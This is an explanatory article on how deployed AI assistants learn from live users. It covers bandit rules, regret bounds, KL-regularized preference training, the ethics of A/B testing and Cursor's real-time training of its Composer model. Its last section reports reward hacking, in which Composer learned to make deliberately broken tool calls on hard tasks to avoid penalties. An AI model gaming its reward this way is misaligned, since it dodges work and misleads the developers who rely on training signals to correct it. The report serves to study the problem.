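# Exploring on real users: what it costs and how to keep it safe in deployed AI assistants

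## Why an assistant that learns from its users must vary what it shows them

In machine learning, exploration means choosing an option partly to find out how good it is, even though another option looks as good or better. Exploitation, or greedy choice, means always choosing the option that currently looks best. The distinction matters for AI assistants, the chatbots and coding tools that run on large language models, because some of their developers now learn from how users react to answers. A user might click a thumbs-down button, keep a suggested edit or repeat a question in irritation, and the developer can train the next version on millions of such reactions. But users react only to the answers they see. To learn about any other answer, the developer has to show it to someone, who may get a worse answer than the assistant could have given.

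Many developers avoid the problem by learning from paid raters or simulations, but real use has an advantage over both. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor trains its coding model on live use, because a developer can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) makes a similar case for chat. Its experiments used a fixed set of past conversations, but the paper predicts much larger gains from a deployed model that keeps updating on its own conversations.

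### One query, two answers

Suppose users of a coding assistant often ask how to undo their last saved change. The assistant can give answer A, a single command, or answer B, a longer explanation with a warning about lost work. Over 1,000 such queries, it gave A 990 times and B 10 times. Users gave a thumbs-up to 693 of the A answers (70%) and 6 of the B answers (60%), but 10 showings of B are too few to tell which answer users prefer. The 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 73% for A and about 31% to 83% for B, so B may be far worse than A or clearly better. Answering another 100,000 queries with A would narrow A's interval but not B's.

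A bandit problem is a repeated choice in which the chooser sees only the result of the option they chose. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay out differently, so each option is called an arm. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, contrasts this with an investor who buys one stock a day. The investor can look up how every other stock did that day, so they don't need to buy a stock just to learn about it. An assistant's developer can't look up how users would have responded to answers they were never shown.

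In an assistant, an arm can be a response, a prompt, a model version or a setting. The problem is contextual if each choice comes with information such as the user's query. A single best arm is then not enough, since B might suit beginners and A experts. The developer needs a good policy, which is a rule that turns a query into a response or a distribution over responses. A language model is itself a policy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains why the bandit framework still fits the usual way of training on preferences, even though a response may run to hundreds of words. Each episode consists of one prompt and one complete response, with one score at the end, and the response does not determine the next prompt. The framework fits long conversations less well.

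The score, or reward, is a number that represents how good the response was. *MARS* (2026), a paper on choosing between models during a session, lists possible sources of it in a deployed assistant, including explicit ratings, accepted edits, completed tasks and preferences between two answers. The developer still has to turn these signals into numbers. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward for Cursor Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Showing a suggestion is therefore better than showing none only when acceptance is more than 25% likely.

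One arm is usually the baseline, the existing, well-understood policy that users would get if the developer tried nothing new. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a company with a decent website, whose manager suspects that a better one exists but cannot afford to lose much revenue while looking for it. The paper calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the company must explore to do well in the long run but is afraid to explore because of the potential loss.

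### Three rules for trying an uncertain answer

A greedy system would show A to the next user, and to everyone after that as long as A's average stayed above 60%. Three standard rules avoid this, and the undo example shows how much they differ.

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest method. In the version that *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) describes, the system shows the best-looking arm with probability 1 − ε and a randomly chosen arm with probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and two arms, A and B, the random pick is B half the time, so if A looks better, the next user has a 5% chance of seeing B. That chance stays at 5% even if B has already failed a thousand times.

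Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules take the uncertainty into account. In the version that Slivkins presents, each arm's score is its average reward plus a margin, √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times users have seen that arm and T is the planned number of rounds. The next user sees the arm with the highest score. With T = 10,000, the margin is 0.14 for A and 1.36 for B, so A scores 0.84 and B scores 1.96. B's score exceeds 1, the highest possible approval rate, because the margin is so wide after only ten showings. The next user certainly sees B. If B's average stayed at 60%, about 320 more users would see it before A's score was higher.

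Thompson sampling was first proposed for medical trials in a 1933 paper, which *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) names as the first on the bandit problem. The system keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average, draws one value at random from each distribution, and shows the arm with the higher draw. The probability of showing an arm therefore equals the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. If every approval rate was equally plausible at the start, B has about a 21% chance of being better than A, so roughly one user in five would see B. That share falls automatically if B keeps doing worse.

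### Regret

To compare such rules, researchers count what they cost. Regret is the total reward lost, over all users so far, compared with always using the best arm:

R(T) = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), summed over rounds t = 1 to T

Here μ* is the mean reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) is the mean reward of the arm shown in round t. A thumbs-up counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Suppose B is the better answer, with a thumbs-up rate of 80% against 70% for A. Five users then arrive.

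| Round | Answer shown | Its mean reward | Loss against the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | A | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | B | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 5 | B | 0.8 | 0 |

The regret R(5) is 0.3 of a thumbs-up. It would have been 0.5 if the assistant had shown A every time, so greedy choice also leads to regret, though no user would notice it. Now suppose that B's true rate is 60%. The same five rounds would then have a regret of 0.2, all from the two users who saw B, and showing A every time would have had none. Because the developer doesn't know which rate is B's true one, nobody can calculate regret from a log, and no rule can keep it near zero in every case.

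Regret is calculated from each answer's average quality, so a user in round 3 who happened to dislike B adds nothing to it. Because regret is a sum, it doesn't show whether a thousand users each lost a little or one user lost a great deal. Researchers mostly study how fast it grows. If a system learns, its regret grows more slowly than the number of users. Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε doesn't achieve this, because a fixed share of users keeps getting a random answer long after the evidence shows which answer is best.

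### Preference training and the reference model

Developers usually change the model itself rather than have the assistant choose between two ready-made answers. They most often do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert breaks into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow users' questions. Next, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which predicts how well people would like a given response. Finally, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

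The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to link comparisons to rewards. It assumes that the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference d between their rewards, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model that chases its scores too hard ends up with responses that score well and serve users badly. Developers therefore hold the language model close to the reference model, the one from which preference training started. They do this with KL regularization, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two agree. Training then maximizes

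average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

A larger β keeps the new model closer to its starting point. Some papers write η for 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty.

The exact solution to this objective makes each response's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). If the reference model answers the undo query with A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, and their mean rewards are 0.7 and 0.8, then B's probability rises to only 2.7% with β = 0.1, but to 99.6% with β = 0.01. Both answers remain possible in either case. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove this in general in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best KL-regularized policy never raises or lowers a response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β). So the best policy under this objective is always partly random, whereas the best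 policy in an ordinary bandit problem can play the best arm every time.

### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation in a deployed assistant's answers would exist even if nobody wanted to learn from it. A language model draws each word, or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution, so two users with the same query often get different answers. Developers can learn from this variation, as Cursor's engineers did with Tab. The model's suggestions vary at random, and training reinforces the ones that users accept. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls such sampling passive exploration and shows its limit. If the reference model almost never gives the best response, a system that only samples from itself may take a very long time to find it. The number of rounds needed can grow exponentially in 1/β, where β is the weight of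 the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

AI companies deliberately show users side-by-side comparisons. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, a site where developers try out its models, warns users that they may occasionally see two responses to one prompt and have to pick the better one. ChatGPT has done the same. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a user quotes the notice "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT" and objects to doing unpaid testing. The user deletes the chat whenever the notice appears, so OpenAI never learns which answer they would have preferred.

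A/B tests are also deliberate. The developer randomly assigns users to two or more prompts or models and compares average outcomes, often sending only a small share of traffic to the new version. Cursor reported that A/B testing for the coding model Composer 1.5 had led to 2.28% more edits that stayed in the user's code and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Which users are exploring depends on which version the developer expected to be better. If the new version already looked better, the users who kept the old one were exploring, because they got the answer that looked worse so that the developer could learn.

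Staged rollouts, in which a developer releases a change to some users first and to the rest later, are harder to classify. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe one in October 2026 for a minor feature, account switching. Developers usually stage a release to limit how many users a fault affects, and the difference between early and late users is a by-product. The rollout becomes exploration once the developer compares the two groups and uses the result to decide whether to continue. The comparison is weaker than an A/B test unless the developer chose the early users at random.

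Releasing a new checkpoint, or saved version of a model in training, can be exploration as well as exploitation, even when each checkpoint is meant to be the best so far. It is exploration if the checkpoint merely looks no worse than the last one and is released partly to collect data. Cursor's practice is an example. The company can release a new Composer checkpoint as often as every five hours. Its engineers concede that an update may be worse in unexpected ways, and they release it if their test suites show no significant regression. Cursor's training method for Tab needs samples from the current model, which only deployment supplies. In 2025, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step, on a service with over 400 million requests a day.

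Some variation is therefore unavoidable, but people disagree about how much to add on purpose. Some favour testing each change on a few users before it reaches everyone. Others regard such tests as research on people, with the duties that research carries. Still others would rely on the variety that queries and random sampling already provide, or would allow deliberate exploration only while performance stays above a guaranteed minimum. They disagree about how few users a test can involve, whether it detects the harm it causes, who bears the burden, whether developers can limit exploration to low-stakes use, and how competition affects developers' restraint.

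## How much users lose while a system learns

Any system that learns reliably has to keep showing inferior options to some users. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) calculated how often it must do so. They consider clinical trials a worthier setting for the problem than slot machines. In a trial, regret counts the patients who got the worse treatment, so it seems a natural measure of harm. For assistants, it works well in some respects and badly in others.

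### The Lai–Robbins bound

When users either approve of an answer or don't, the bound for large T is

N(T) ≥ ln T / KL(p, p*)

N(T) is the expected number of users, out of T in all, who see the inferior version. Its approval rate is p, the best version's is p*, and ln is the natural logarithm. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that developers use to hold a model close to its reference model. Between two approval rates it equals

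KL(p, p*) = p ln(p/p*) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p*))

When the two rates are closer, the divergence is smaller and more users must see the inferior version. Each of those users loses an average of p* − p good answers, so the minimum regret is N(T) times that gap. With several inferior versions, the total is the sum of the losses from each.

The formula follows from how much evidence the system needs before it drops a version. Suppose version A satisfies 70% of users and version B 68%, but as far as the developer knows, B might satisfy slightly more than 70%. If it did, the system should show B to almost everyone, and dropping it by mistake would cause a loss proportional to T. The system therefore has to keep the chance of such a mistake down to about 1 in T. Only users who see B provide evidence about B, and each adds KL(0.68, 0.70), on average, to the logarithm of the odds that B is worse.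 Odds of T to 1 have a logarithm of ln T, so the system needs to show B to about ln T / KL users.

The bound holds only for rules that learn which version is better. Lai and Robbins require the regret to grow more slowly than any positive power of T, whatever the approval rates are. Without this condition, a system that always showed A would break the bound when A was best, because it would have no regret. The 1985 paper also gives rules, based on upper confidence bounds, whose regret approaches the minimum as T grows. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates a more general form of the bound that covers graded rewards, such as a score out of ten. It uses the divergence from the inferior version's actual rewards to the most similar pattern of rewards that would have made that version the best.

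### Two versions and 10 million answers

Suppose the assistant gives 10 million answers. KL(0.68, 0.70) is about 0.00094 and ln 10,000,000 is about 16.1, so the bound gives about 17,100 uses of the worse version. Each use loses 0.02 of a good answer on average, for a total loss of about 340 good answers. Using the worse version for all 10 million answers would lose 200,000.

Many developers would run an A/B test of fixed size instead. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the test needs about 8,400 users per version. The users who get the worse version lose about 170 good answers in total, half the Lai–Robbins figure. But regret also includes the good answers lost after the test if the developer chooses the worse version. One such test in five is inconclusive. If the developer then keeps the old version, and it is the worse one,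 nearly all of the 10 million answers come from it. Averaged over all test outcomes, this adds about 40,000 lost answers. Shipping whichever version scored higher, even if the difference isn't significant, adds only about 500, because the chance of picking the worse one is about 0.25%.

A larger test would do better still. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) gives a formula for the best size of a fixed test when the developer knows the gap in advance. Here the best size is about 13,400 users per version, with an expected loss of about 270 answers during the test and 40 from wrong verdicts. The total of 310 can be slightly below the bound's 340 because the developer used the gap to plan the test and because the bound describes what happens as T becomes very large.

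The developer runs the test because they don't know the gap, and Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore consider it hopeless to fix the test's size in advance without knowing it. A test can instead run until the evidence is strong enough, after which the developer commits to one version. For two arms with normally distributed rewards, they proved that, for large T, even the best rule of this kind has twice the regret of a rule that never commits. A system that has committed can't switch to the other version when later results are disappointing.

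A larger gap changes both the total and the loss per person:

| Approval rates | Uses of the worse version | Good answers lost | Loss per use | Loss if everyone gets the worse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 68% | about 17,100 | about 340 | 0.02 | 200,000 |
| 70% and 50% | about 185 | about 37 | 0.2 | 2,000,000 |

A version that satisfies only 50% of users is quick to detect, so few people need to see it. The total loss is about a ninth as large, but each person who sees it loses ten times as much. Developers would therefore worry about different experiments depending on whether they want to limit the total loss or protect each user.

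### Very small differences

For 70% against 69.9%, the formula gives 6.8 million uses of the worse version. Tossing a coin for every user would give only 5 million, so 10 million answers must be too few for the formula to apply. In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) find that regret at first grows almost in a straight line, because the system can't yet tell the versions apart, and grows like ln T only after a transition. They warn that applications may not reach this last phase, especially with many versions. Their results also set a minimum for the early losses. With 70% against 68%, any rule that shows the better version at least as often as random choice would still gives the worse one, on average, to at least a quarter of the first 130 or so users.

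Another bound covers the worst case. For any rule and any number of arms K, some set of approval rates makes the expected regret over T answers at least (1/20)√(KT), as long as T is at least K. With two versions and 10 million answers, that is at least about 224 lost answers.

The square root comes from balancing two losses. If the gap is Δ, the system needs on the order of 1/Δ² users to detect it, and each loses Δ, for a total of about 1/Δ. This total rises as the gap shrinks, but it can't exceed ΔT, the loss from showing everyone the worse version. The two are equal when Δ = 1/√T, where both are √T. With 10 million answers, that is a gap of 0.03 percentage points and a loss of around 3,200 answers, ignoring constant factors. Unavoidable regret is therefore highest when the gap is too small for any user to notice.

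### Regret as a measure of harm

The main strength of regret as a measure is that it includes the harm of not learning. In the example, users lose a few hundred answers with good exploration and may lose 200,000 if the system never tests. *Beyond P-Values* (2026), a paper on AI in health systems that learn from their own practice, interprets medical regret as delayed treatment, prolonged illness and avoidable complications. Traditional statistical tests don't add up such losses over time. But the paper also accepts the concern that minimizing regret could encourage unethical experiments, and it recommends limits on exploration, including counting some errors more heavily than others when calculating losses.

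Regret compares users' results with those of the best arm, not with what users would have had without the test. Suppose a developer tests an old version that satisfies 68% of users against a new one that satisfies 70%, with 8,400 users on each. The regret is about 170, even though neither group is worse off on average than it would have been without the test. If the old version instead satisfies 70% and the new one 68%, the regret is still about 170, but the test has given 8,400 people a worse assistant.

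Measuring losses against the baseline separates the two cases. Wu and colleagues do this by requiring the total reward to stay above a set fraction of what the baseline would have earned. But the requirement applies only to the total, so small gains for many users can offset a serious loss to one.

### Small annoyances and serious injuries

Regret itself can also hide a severe loss among minor ones. Of the 340 lost answers, 339 might be long-winded explanations and one a command that deleted a week of someone's work. With thumbs-up ratings, the deletion counts no more than a single long-winded explanation. The developer could give the deletion a large negative score, but enough long-winded explanations would still add up to the same loss.

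Researchers have tried to address this by changing what counts as the best arm. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) lists several replacements for the average reward. An early one is mean–variance, used in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013), which penalizes an arm for unpredictable rewards. The paper acknowledges the well-known flaw that this measure penalizes unexpectedly high rewards as well as unexpectedly low ones. Suppose an arm's score is its variance minus 0.4 times its mean, and lower is better. An arm that always earns 0 scores 0. An arm that earns 0 half the time and 1 the other half has a variance of 0.25 and a mean of 0.5, so it scores 0.05, and the measure favours the arm that always earns 0.

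Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this by averaging only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. For example, suppose a useful answer from a coding assistant earns a reward of 1, a useless one earns 0, and one that destroys work earns −4. Version C of the assistant is useful 90% of the time and useless 10% of the time. Version D is useful 95% of the time, useless 4% of the time, and destroys work 1% of the time. A system that minimizes ordinary regret would settle on D, which has the higher average reward, 0.91 against 0.90. A system that uses CVaR would settle on C, because the worst 5% of outcomes average 0 for C and −0.8 for D.

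However, CVaR is only as informative as the reward. With thumbs-up ratings, the worst 5% of outcomes are all zeros whether a version's approval rate is 70% or 68%, so CVaR is the same for both. The system also has to show each arm to users to learn how bad its worst outcomes are. If an answer destroys work once in 1,000 uses, there is an even chance that the first 690 or so users will see nothing wrong.

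Regret based on risk is usually still a sum. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), which applies the method to emotion regulation in mobile health, adds up the gap in CVaR between the chosen arm and the best arm over every use, so two bad experiences count exactly twice as much as one. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020) instead sets a threshold and treats any arm whose risk exceeds it as unacceptable, however good its average. This is closer to how people usually think about serious injury, but someone has to choose the threshold.

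*Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018) further distinguishes methods designed to perform as well as the arm with the best CVaR from methods designed to control the risk of all the rewards the system collects. Only the second kind covers what happens to users while the system is still exploring arms it will later reject.

### Unlucky runs

Expected regret averages over all the ways an experiment could turn out, and a few of them can be much worse than the rest. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) studied rules that reach the Lai–Robbins minimum, including Thompson sampling. They found that for many kinds of continuous reward, the chance that regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x, so a loss ten times as large is still about a tenth as likely.

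Yes-or-no rewards make large losses somewhat rarer, but only slightly when the versions are similar. Fan and Glynn's result for KL-UCB, a refined upper-confidence-bound rule, implies that the chance of losing more than x falls roughly as 1/x^1.06 when the two versions succeed 70% and 68% of the time, and as 1/x^1.74 when they succeed 70% and 50% of the time.

The usual cause is bad luck at the start. If the first users to see the better version dislike it, the system shows it less often and is slow to collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. About ln T unlucky ratings are enough to cause a loss proportional to T. Overrating the worse version for as long would take far more bad luck, because the system keeps showing that version and collecting evidence about it.

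More exploration makes such runs rarer. Fan and Glynn show that if an upper-confidence-bound rule explores 1 + b times as much, the chance of regret above x falls at least as fast as 1/x^(1+b). Doubling exploration therefore makes that chance fall at least as fast as 1/x², but about twice as many users see the worse version in an ordinary run. Extra exploration also gives some protection against wrong assumptions, such as underestimating how much the best arm's rewards vary. That mistake can make the expected regret of an optimized rule grow as a power of T instead of ln T.

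*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to a much wider range of rewards. It describes expected regret as a coarse summary, because an unlucky run of a clinical trial could give many patients an inferior treatment. But limiting unlucky runs limits only the total regret, not the loss to any one person. In a bad run of the 70% and 68% example, millions of people would each lose 0.02 of a good answer on average, and perhaps none would be seriously harmed, while a run with very low regret could include the deleted week of work.

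### Later harm and later users

Regret also leaves out harm that appears after the round ends. A user may follow a faulty instruction and discover the damage days later, after the system has recorded its reward. A user who gives up on the assistant after a bad answer sends no more queries, so they add no more regret. A confident wrong answer that earns a thumbs-up counts as a success, because regret is calculated only from recorded rewards. Risk-averse versions have the same weakness because they use the same rewards.

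A total also doesn't show who bears the loss. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) separately measure minority regret, the part of this loss that falls on a smaller group of users. They also describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one.

Simple regret doesn't count losses to current users. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* explains that it applies when the system tests for a set number of rounds and then recommends one arm. Simple regret is the gap between the best arm and the recommended one. In the A/B test with 8,400 users per version, the developer who ships the higher-scoring version has a 0.25% chance of choosing the one that is worse by 0.02, so the expected simple regret is 0.00005 per later user. That figure excludes the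 170 answers lost during the test.

*Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the lower a rule keeps regret during the test, the higher its simple regret must be in the worst case. If the regret during the test is R, simple regret can't fall faster than e^(−CR), where C is a constant that depends on the arms. For a rule whose regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of test users, simple regret falls no faster than a power of that number. If the developer divides the users equally among the arms, simple regret falls exponentially with the number of users. In a long enough test, a rule that keeps regret low for the test users is therefore more likely than an equal split to leave later users with the wrong version.

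## The case for live experiments: test on a few before changing everyone

A developer who replaces an assistant's model for everyone at once is also experimenting on users, because nobody knows for certain how the new model will do. Without random assignment, the developer learns little from the experiment. Suppose a company replaces its model on a Monday, and over the next week the share of answers that earn a thumbs-up falls from 70% to 68%. The new model may be worse, or a university term may have started that week and brought in students with harder questions. If a random half of users had kept the old model, both halves would have asked much the same mix of questions, and the company could tell the two explanations apart.

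Supporters of live experiments want developers to test each change on some users before everyone gets it. Developers who never test can lose hundreds of times as many good answers as those who test well, and a small test also limits the damage from a bad release. Suppose a new version satisfies 50% of users instead of 70%. Over 10 million questions, it loses 2 million good answers if everyone gets it, but only 20,000 if the developer tests it on 1% of users and then withdraws it.

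### The A/B illusion

Many people are nevertheless more suspicious of a company that randomly assigns users to one of two versions than of a company that gives everyone one of those versions untested. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, calls this mistake the A/B illusion. In *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, Meyer and Chabris point out that Facebook and the dating site OkCupid both launched products with unknown effects on people's moods and love lives, but caused ethical alarm only when they ran experiments.

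Meyer illustrates the argument in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015). A chief executive suspects that some employees save too little in the company's 401(k), a US workplace retirement plan, and that a letter showing what colleagues of the same age save might encourage them to save more. The executive could act on a hunch and send the letter to everyone or to no one, but would then never learn what difference it made. Meyer argues that if either choice is acceptable for the whole staff, it should also be acceptable to send the letter to a random half of them. The executive could have sent the letter to any of these employees without an experiment, and they have not consented to any of the three plans.

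Live experiments are worth running because hunches are often wrong. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) describe a test in which Pearson Education randomly gave schools one of three versions of its teaching software, two with encouraging messages for students and one without. Critics condemned the experiment when the media reported it, but it found that students without the messages attempted more problems. A company relying on instinct might well have given the messages to everyone.

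Meyer defends fewer experiments than the op-ed's title suggests. The argument covers low-risk tests of how a company's practices affect its continuing users, who stand to benefit from the results, and only where asking for consent would spoil those results. It doesn't cover tests of how to extract more money from users, or of practices that are wrong in themselves, such as a social network trying to swing an election. Meyer also favours independent review before a test and an explanation to users afterwards, both of which are central to the view that such tests are research on people.

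Facebook and OkCupid tested products that millions of people were already using. Meyer thinks some innovations should be tested on small groups before release, as new drugs are, because serious harm is likely enough to justify the delay. Meyer's example is thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects on a large scale. Small trials have limits, since somebody still has to try the innovation first and a brief trial may miss harm that is subtle or slow to emerge. But tests of digital products tend to be quick and cheap, so Meyer thinks their makers have a stronger duty to test before release.

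The coin-toss argument assumes that the developer could properly give either version to everyone, so it works best when both look about equally good. That assumption is plausible for a new model that has passed every check. It is less plausible for answer B to the undo query, which only ten users had seen and which looked worse than the usual answer. A developer who would not give that answer to everyone needs another reason to give it to a few, and the obvious reason is that later users will benefit from what the developer learns. Meyer's condition that test users share in the benefit then matters a great deal, because a daily user who gets one bad answer may get better ones for months afterwards, while someone who visits only once gets none of that improvement.

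### Do people object to the experiment or to what is in it?

Meyer and colleagues tested whether the illusion exists outside a few public scandals. In 16 online studies, they asked 5,873 people in the United States to rate how appropriate a fictional decision was, from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that the director prints the steps on every doctor's badge, others that the director puts up posters, and others that the director randomly assigns patients to one of the two methods. The average rating was 3.93 for the badges and 4.35 for the posters, but only 2.74 for the experiment. Health professionals gave similar answers in a later study.

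The written explanations are harder to reconcile with a consistent principle. In four of the experiments, 18% of those who rated a test complained that patients had not consented or received notice. Fewer than 1% of those who rated an untested policy did, although those patients had not consented either. About a quarter of those who rated a test objected to "experimenting" on people or treating them like guinea pigs, compared with one of the 791 people who rated a policy.

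Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Critical Condition*, reached the opposite conclusion. In six studies of corporate experiments, participants found an experiment no less acceptable than the least acceptable policy it tested. If they accepted every policy, they also accepted the experiment, even when it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent.

*Experimentation Aversion* (2019), by the same three researchers, explains how the ratings that Meyer and colleagues collected could mislead. Suppose a restaurant randomly serves desserts containing either milk or peanuts. If 30% of diners can't eat milk and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% object to each dessert but 60% object to the experiment, even though none of them has anything against experiments. The percentages from seven of Meyer and colleagues' scenarios fit this explanation fairly well. The last column below shows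 how many people would object to at least one policy if objections to the two were independent.

| Scenario | Object to policy A | Object to policy B | Object to the experiment | Expected to object to A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 22.9% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 28.3% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
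| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 32.1% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 36.5% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 35.6% |

The expected figures are somewhat too high, because people who dislike one policy tend to dislike the other. Dietvorst and colleagues allowed for this in their reanalysis of the ratings and still found no aversion to experiments, with an average rating of 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the less acceptable policy. They reject the hospital scenario because the director in the experiment, unlike the director in the policy versions, knows of two life-saving reminders and withholds one of them for no stated reason.

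The obvious remedy is to ask each person about both policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) did so in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, with 1,955 people and five scenarios. In every scenario except self-driving cars, people on average rated the experiment below whichever policy they liked least. For retirement plans, the experiment scored 3.36 and the less popular policy 3.77. Across the five scenarios, 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert example can't explain. Although 44% ranked the experiment as the worst option, 37% ranked it as the best.

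Later attempts to repeat the finding gave mixed results. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies by Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis. They found the aversion when they copied one of the original studies exactly, but found no general aversion in six variations, which drew on several Western countries and changed details such as the tense of the description. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the exact copy succeeded and that the other six studies changed too many things at once to tell which mattered. They add that the aversion did appear on some of the measures.

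People may also disapprove of an experiment and still choose it. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied a German programme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% of participants thought an experiment was the morally best way to run it, but 61% said they would choose one. In a second group, each person's vote had a chance of deciding what happened to 200 real households, and 72% voted for the experiment. So did 67% of a small group of policy experts. Participants were choosing for other people, and they had a chance to earn money later by predicting the results, which gave them a personal reason to want the information.

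These studies suggest that some people do object to randomization itself, but that the objection depends heavily on wording and weakens when people think about what the experiment is for. The nine topics that Meyer and colleagues covered did not include chatbots, so we can only guess how an assistant's users would answer. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that a company can make most experiments acceptable by leaving out policies that people would reject outside an experiment, and doing so would help however those users answered. Meyer's coin toss depends on a similar condition.

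### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor has gone further than occasional tests by training its model Composer on live use. Jackson and colleagues described the method, which they call real-time RL (reinforcement learning), in March 2026. The code editor first records how users respond to the current checkpoint, collecting billions of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). Cursor's systems then convert the responses into rewards and use them to calculate how to adjust all of the model's weights. If the new checkpoint passes the engineers' tests, it reaches users about five hours after the cycle began.

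Speed matters because old data soon becomes misleading. Suppose users like it when Composer asks a question before a large edit, so training makes it ask more often. After a few updates Composer may be asking often enough, or too often, but user reactions to the old checkpoint would still favour more questions. Cursor therefore wants data that is fully or almost fully on-policy, meaning it comes from the same model being trained. Even then, the signal is so noisy that the engineers need large batches to see progress.

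The checks before release include CursorBench, a set of tasks that Cursor took from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two widely used public benchmarks. The requests are also shorter and vaguer, as real ones tend to be. But they come from professional engineers at one company, so a checkpoint could pass and still serve beginners badly.

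The A/B tests of Composer 1.5 showed a 2.28% rise in surviving edits, a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-ups and a 10.3% shorter wait. These gains are modest, and Cursor gave no sample sizes or margins of error. Its earlier work on Tab changed more. Cursor reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these figures mean that users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28) but rejected far fewer. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

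Jackson and colleagues also argue that no simulation could fully replace this data, because any model of a user will contain errors, which training will carry into Composer. This is a good reason to use live data for some things, such as learning how much explanation people want, but not a reason to abandon simulation. Cursor itself trained Composer 2 with reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks in simulated sessions, where a bad attempt affects no users.

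### Do real users expose a model that cheats?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward, or avoiding a low one, without doing what the developer wanted. Jackson and colleagues report two cases. In one, Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It uses tool calls to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained a broken one. For example, if a success earned 1, a failure earned −1, and the chance of success was 30%, an honest attempt would earn −0.4 on average, while a broken call would earn 0. Training made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely but didn't penalize broken calls, so broken calls became more common. The engineers fixed this by counting them as failures.

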